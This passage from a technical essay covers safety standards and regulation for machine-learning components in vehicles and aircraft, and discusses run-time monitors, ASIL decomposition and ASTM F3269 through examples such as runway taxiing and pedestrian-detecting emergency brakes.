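Outside the car industry, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a January 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that developers can assess with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. A small network that reproduces a table of stopping distances may be close to Class I. The pedestrian detector belongs in Class II only if an assessor accepts that methods such as AMLAS make up for the missing specification.

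A technical report contains no requirements, so ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission are preparing a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, to follow the report. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's mistakes, and AI tools for developing safety functions. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

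The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains current. In January 2024, UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that a third edition, with updates for AI, would be released in 2027. The latest available ISO project records, for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, show both parts at the second working draft stage. The comment period for Part 1 closed on 3 March 2026. Both drafts still have to go through later rounds of comments and voting, so ISO would have to move quickly to publish in 2027.

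The new edition may also change less for learned components than its timing suggests. The draft scope of Part 7 still excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, so a detector that misses a pedestrian without malfunctioning would still fall under ISO 21448. ISO had only just registered the second edition of that standard as a project, according to its June 2026 records.

The United Nations rules on automated driving are the largest step towards binding requirements. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the same rules under two treaties, as AFP reported in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The 1958 treaty provides for countries to recognise one another's vehicle approvals, but the 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, does not.

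The rules include much of what the voluntary standards require. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system, test their vehicles in simulation and on tracks and real roads, document a safety case, and monitor and report on the vehicles after launch. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft rules, calls the safety case their "center of gravity". It adds that authorities may demand audits, demonstrations or further tests. This gives a reviewer the power that the Nimrod's independent adviser failed to use.

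The version under the 1958 agreement, draft Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in October 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the agreement's 62 parties six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, object. Officials expect it to enter into force in January 2027. The version under the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, depends on national rules. Canada is expected to update its standards over the coming years, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

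ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and the AMLAS method are voluntary, but they can become binding if a law refers to them or a carmaker writes them into a supplier's contract. The UN rules do not cover systems that assist a human driver, so they will not require a safety case for the learned emergency brake in an ordinary car.

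## Can a conventional monitor carry the safety requirement?

Learning assurance and the new road-vehicle standards are mostly meant to make the learned component more trustworthy. Engineers can instead accept that it will sometimes be wrong and add a run-time monitor, a simpler component that checks the learned component's output and switches to a fallback if acting on that output would be dangerous. They can build the monitor and the fallback under the ordinary V-model, with full requirements, readable code and structural coverage. If these two parts can keep the system safe by themselves, engineers don't need a complete specification for the network.

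### Simple code that guards complex code

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting programs. Suppose engineers have proved that a bubble sort program is correct but cannot verify a much faster sorting program. They run the fast program and check that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, they use bubble sort instead. For a million items, the check takes 999,999 comparisons, while bubble sort can need about 500 billion.

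The check has to cover every property the requirement depends on. A faulty sorting program might return an ordered list of the wrong numbers, which would pass a check on order alone. Sha therefore adds a small verified program that lets the fast sorting program rearrange items but not change, add or delete them. The system then sorts correctly whatever the fast program does.

Aircraft control is harder to monitor, because it may be impossible to tell whether a particular command is correct. The Simplex architecture, which Seto, Sha and colleagues described in 1998, relies on an easier check. The monitor predicts the state that a command would lead to, and rejects the command if the simple backup controller could not recover from that state. Otherwise it lets the command through, even if it is a poor one.

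Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex, while its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise, so that the secondary one can take over if needed.

Engineers must verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have assumed. None of this depends on how good the complex component is, so it could be a neural network or an adaptive component that keeps learning in service.

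### Moving the high grade to the checker

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, proposed a similar arrangement for automated vehicles, which they call a monitor/actuator pair. The complex part decides what the vehicle should do, and a simpler part checks it. They thought certifying the complex algorithms themselves was still a significant challenge, but that this design could let developers use existing software safety methods. Borg and colleagues also recommended "safety cage" architectures after their workshops with Swedish vehicle makers.

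ISO 26262 has a rule called decomposition that fits this design. Engineers may divide a safety requirement between two independent elements, which can lower the grade of one or both. If QM counts as 0, ASIL A as 1 and so on up to 4 for ASIL D, the grades in each permitted split add up to the original grade. An ASIL D requirement can become C and A, B and B, or D and QM. When one element performs a function and the other checks it, the standard recommends giving the checker the higher grade. The network could then have grade QM, provided the checker meets ASIL D.

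One hazard, which the analysts graded ASIL D, is that the emergency brake stops the car hard on a busy motorway with nothing ahead. The learned detector could request braking, and a programmed checker would pass on the request only if the radar had confirmed an object in the car's path. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a child, the checker blocks the request. Blocking it is safe for this hazard because the driver still has control of the car.

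Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Engineers therefore look for a single cause that could defeat both, such as the failure of a shared power supply, and for ways one element could disable the other. If the network and the checker share a processor, a network that runs too long could delay the checker past its 50-millisecond deadline. Separate computers would prevent that delay, but they would not help if both elements used the same camera and low sun blinded it.

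### The aviation standard

In aviation, this approach is called run-time assurance. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269 for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and a second edition in 2021. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes a draft of the second edition. A safety monitor watches the aircraft, the "complex function" or both, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when necessary. An input manager checks incoming data before these parts use them.

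The monitor, switch and recovery function need the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If an autopilot's task requires level A, these three parts must meet level A. The autopilot itself can then be a commercial product without the development records that DO-178C requires. European developers may benefit less, because EASA does not initially allow them to lower a neural network's assurance level in this way.

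F3269 also uses coverage to mean coverage of operating conditions instead of code. For every combination of speed, sensor range and other relevant conditions, the aircraft needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep it safe. If either is missing, engineers must develop it or forbid the aircraft to operate under those conditions.

Engineers then set the threshold at which the monitor takes over. The threshold must leave the recovery function enough room to work, and the design must prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth, for example by returning control only once the aircraft is well inside the safe region.

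One aim of the standard is to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with as little new approval work as possible. This would help a team that often retrains its network, because the evidence for the monitor does not depend on the network's weights. However, if retraining made the network worse, it would trigger the fallback more often.

*ASTM F3269* includes an example from an FAA specialist in which the autopilot keeps learning in flight, with the pilot as a second fallback. The example does not imply FAA approval of such a system. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until researchers can prove enough about neural networks.

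### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

Boeing developed an experimental system that uses a neural network to steer an aircraft along the centre of a runway. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a comparable system, in which a network with more than two million parameters uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft using those estimates.

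In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched automatically for conditions that would make Boeing's system fail in a flight simulator. Under some of these conditions, the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. Retraining eliminated several kinds of failure, but the researchers did not show that none remained.

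Collins Aerospace then surrounded the network with run-time monitors. Cofer (2020), in *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, lists three that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline:

| Monitor | How it estimates the distance | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity over time | By preference |
| Conventional computer vision | Finds the painted line by its edges and pattern | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
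| Inertial sensors | Adds up the measured acceleration over time | If neither of the others is available |

The inertial estimate is a last resort because its errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared shifts the estimated position by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

Another component uses the chosen estimate to issue one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Suppose the runway's edge is 15 metres from the centreline, the wheels extend 3 metres from the middle of the aircraft, and the position estimate could be wrong by 2 metres. That leaves a margin of 10 metres. If the aircraft points 10 degrees away from the centreline, it moves about 0.17 metres sideways for every metre forward.

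At 10 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs 30 metres to stop and drifts 5.2 metres sideways. The monitor must therefore command a halt when the aircraft is 4.8 metres from the centreline. At 5 metres per second the drift is only 1.5 metres, so the monitor can delay the halt until the aircraft is 8.5 metres from the centreline. As Cofer explains, the slow command reduces unnecessary stops by allowing time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to increase.

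To test the design, the team used badly trained networks. One had learned only from morning images and ran at four in the afternoon, and another had learned only from afternoon images and ran at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

These results show that the design can work, but Cofer does not report the number of runs, so we cannot calculate a failure rate from them. Even 30 runs without a failure would only put an upper bound of about 10% on the rate. The three estimates are also not fully independent, because the system can use the vision estimate to reset the GPS position, and can use either of those to start the inertial estimate. If the vision program followed the wrong painted line, its error could spread to the other two estimates.

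The taxiing problem suits a monitor because an aircraft's position and a map are enough to determine whether it is on the runway, with no need to interpret an image, and because the aircraft can usually stop if something goes wrong.

Collins later applied the same approach to avoiding other aircraft. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a neural network and a conventional backup planner that each generate a route. The monitor predicts where each route would take the aircraft and where the other aircraft will fly, then selects a route. It gets the other aircraft's position from ADS-B, a radio signal in which aircraft broadcast their positions.

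### Who checks for the pedestrian?

Pedestrians do not broadcast their positions, so to catch a missed pedestrian, a monitor would have to detect that person itself, which is the network's task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states the general rule that a monitor can detect a violation only if it has access to the relevant information about the system and its surroundings.

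In Sha's example, checking that a list is sorted is far easier than sorting it, but checking that an image contains no pedestrians is about as hard as finding all the pedestrians in it. A second neural network could do the checking, but it would also lack a complete specification and would tend to miss the same people as the first.

A conventional checker could brake for anything solid in the car's path without identifying it. The first version of the emergency brake does roughly this with radar, and the manufacturer could keep it as a fallback behind the learned detector. It would help a person standing directly in front of the car if the radar detected them. It might also brake for a drinks can or a gully cover.

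Such a checker is much less useful for protecting people beside the road. Suppose a child standing one metre from the car's path could run into that path at 2 metres per second. The car would have half a second to stop. Even if it detected the child instantly and braked at 8 metres per second squared, it could travel no faster than 4 metres per second, or about 14 km/h. A checker that cannot distinguish a child from a lamp post would have to impose that limit beside every lamp post. Few people would buy a car with this restriction, although a warehouse robot could work at that speed.

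The brake's two hazards, missed pedestrians and unnecessary braking, also call for opposite rules. Suppose the network finds 98% of pedestrians and the radar finds 90%. If the car brakes only when both agree, it avoids many false alarms but responds to at most 90% of pedestrians, so the checker that prevented unnecessary braking on the motorway would make missed pedestrians more common. If the car brakes when either finds someone, it responds to at least 98% of pedestrians but also brakes for the false alarms of both.

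### Can a monitor recognise unfamiliar images?

A novelty detector checks the input instead of the network's answer. If the image is too unfamiliar, the car can slow down or stop relying on the network. Cofer's taxiing system had such a monitor but used it only to help decide when the aircraft could recover from a temporary slow or halt command. SMIRK's anomaly detector reduced false detections but not the number of missed pedestrians.

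The National Academies explain why such monitors can fail. A novelty detector compares the network's internal representation of a new object with its representations of familiar ones. But networks tend to learn only the features they need for their training task. If a network has learned to distinguish people from vehicles mainly by their width, it may represent a person carrying a mattress much like a small car. The detector would then not raise an alarm.

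Engineers can train the detector on more varied data and test it on unfamiliar objects kept out of training. But the National Academies found that these methods are valid only if the training data already vary in every important way that future unfamiliar inputs will differ, which nobody can check before deployment.

It is easier to test whether a car is within its operational design domain, because engineers can list many of the ways the car could leave it. A system meant for motorways in good weather could use GPS to check the road and a camera to check for fog. But if the fog check uses a learned component, that component will make errors of its own.

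A novelty detector is still useful as an extra safeguard, but it is weak support for an ASIL D requirement because an assessor cannot tell how often it will fail on the inputs where the car most depends on it.

### False alarms and the time to respond

A monitor with a low error rate can still interrupt too often. At 20 images a second, a novelty detector that wrongly rejects one image in 10,000 will raise a false alarm about every eight minutes. Developers may respond by making the monitor less sensitive or by delaying its action, as Uber did by one second.

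A milder response can make false alarms less disruptive. The National Academies suggest that if a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and move closer, which may allow the vision system to recognise the object. The slow command in the taxiing system works on the same principle.

Another option is to intervene as late as possible. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground, waits until after a human pilot would normally have manoeuvred. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, this reduces possible interference with the mission. The system contains no machine learning, and the complex component it checks is the pilot.

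Intervening late leaves little margin for error. At 36 km/h, the emergency brake needs 6.25 metres to stop the car. If the fallback waits until a pedestrian is 8 metres away, it has 0.175 seconds to confirm the object and apply the brakes. The Tempe crash showed that a person is a poor fallback at such short notice.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. A driverless car that brakes to a halt in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a collision, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. In these cases the fallback must keep the vehicle moving under control until it reaches a safe place. Koopman and Wagner suggest reducing the cost of this fallback with "safing missions", such as driving a car to the hard shoulder and parking.

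Backup hardware is less likely to fail during a short mission. If the backup computer fails at random once every 10,000 hours on average and needs one minute to park the car, it has about one chance in 600,000 of failing during that minute. This calculation does not cover perception errors, such as failing to detect a stranded motorist on the hard shoulder.

The surroundings can also determine whether a fallback is acceptable. *ASTM F3269* describes a German study of unmanned cargo aircraft that fly low over unpopulated areas. If an aircraft leaves its permitted area, the monitor ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated one. Ending a flight this way would be much harder to justify in a city. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of a system for unmanned aircraft in urban areas, with run-time assurance that is independent of the unassured autopilot. The system assesses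 risk during the flight, and either the software or a pilot can start a contingency manoeuvre.

### When is a monitor enough?

A monitor can carry the whole safety requirement if it meets five conditions. The aircraft taxiing system comes much closer to meeting them than a monitor for missed pedestrians does.

| Condition | Aircraft leaving the runway | Brake missing a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor can detect the danger without relying on a learned component | Yes, from position data and a map | Only partly, with radar |
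| A verified fallback can keep the system safe from every state in which it may take over | Yes, if the aircraft can halt safely | Braking works if the car is still far enough away |
| The monitor and fallback have enough time to act | Yes, if the threshold allows for speed and heading | Not always, if someone steps out close to the car |
| No likely fault can defeat both the learned component and its monitor | Mostly, although the position estimates can affect one another | Possible with separate sensors, but some people may be hard for both to detect |
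| False alarms are rare or harmless enough for people to keep using the monitor | Plausible, but the demonstration did not measure it | Difficult if the car brakes for every solid object |

Engineers must show that these conditions hold throughout the operational design domain. If the conditions hold in only part of it, engineers can restrict the system to that part or provide other evidence for the rest. Even in aviation, researchers do not treat monitors as a complete solution. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assessed run-time assurance among other methods and still recommended new standards and certification processes for AI.

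A partial monitor can make the network's target less demanding. Suppose the emergency brake is allowed to miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the radar fallback catches 90% of the people the network misses, the network is allowed to miss one in 100. A team can demonstrate that rate with about 300 encounters without a miss, instead of 3,000.

But the team also has to justify the 90% figure for the people the network misses, who may also be harder than average for the radar to detect. By the 3/*n* rule, the radar must detect about 30 such people without missing any. If the network misses one pedestrian in 100, finding those 30 people takes about 3,000 encounters, as many as testing the complete brake would take. The team saves work only if it can find the network's misses more efficiently, for instance by searching recorded drives.
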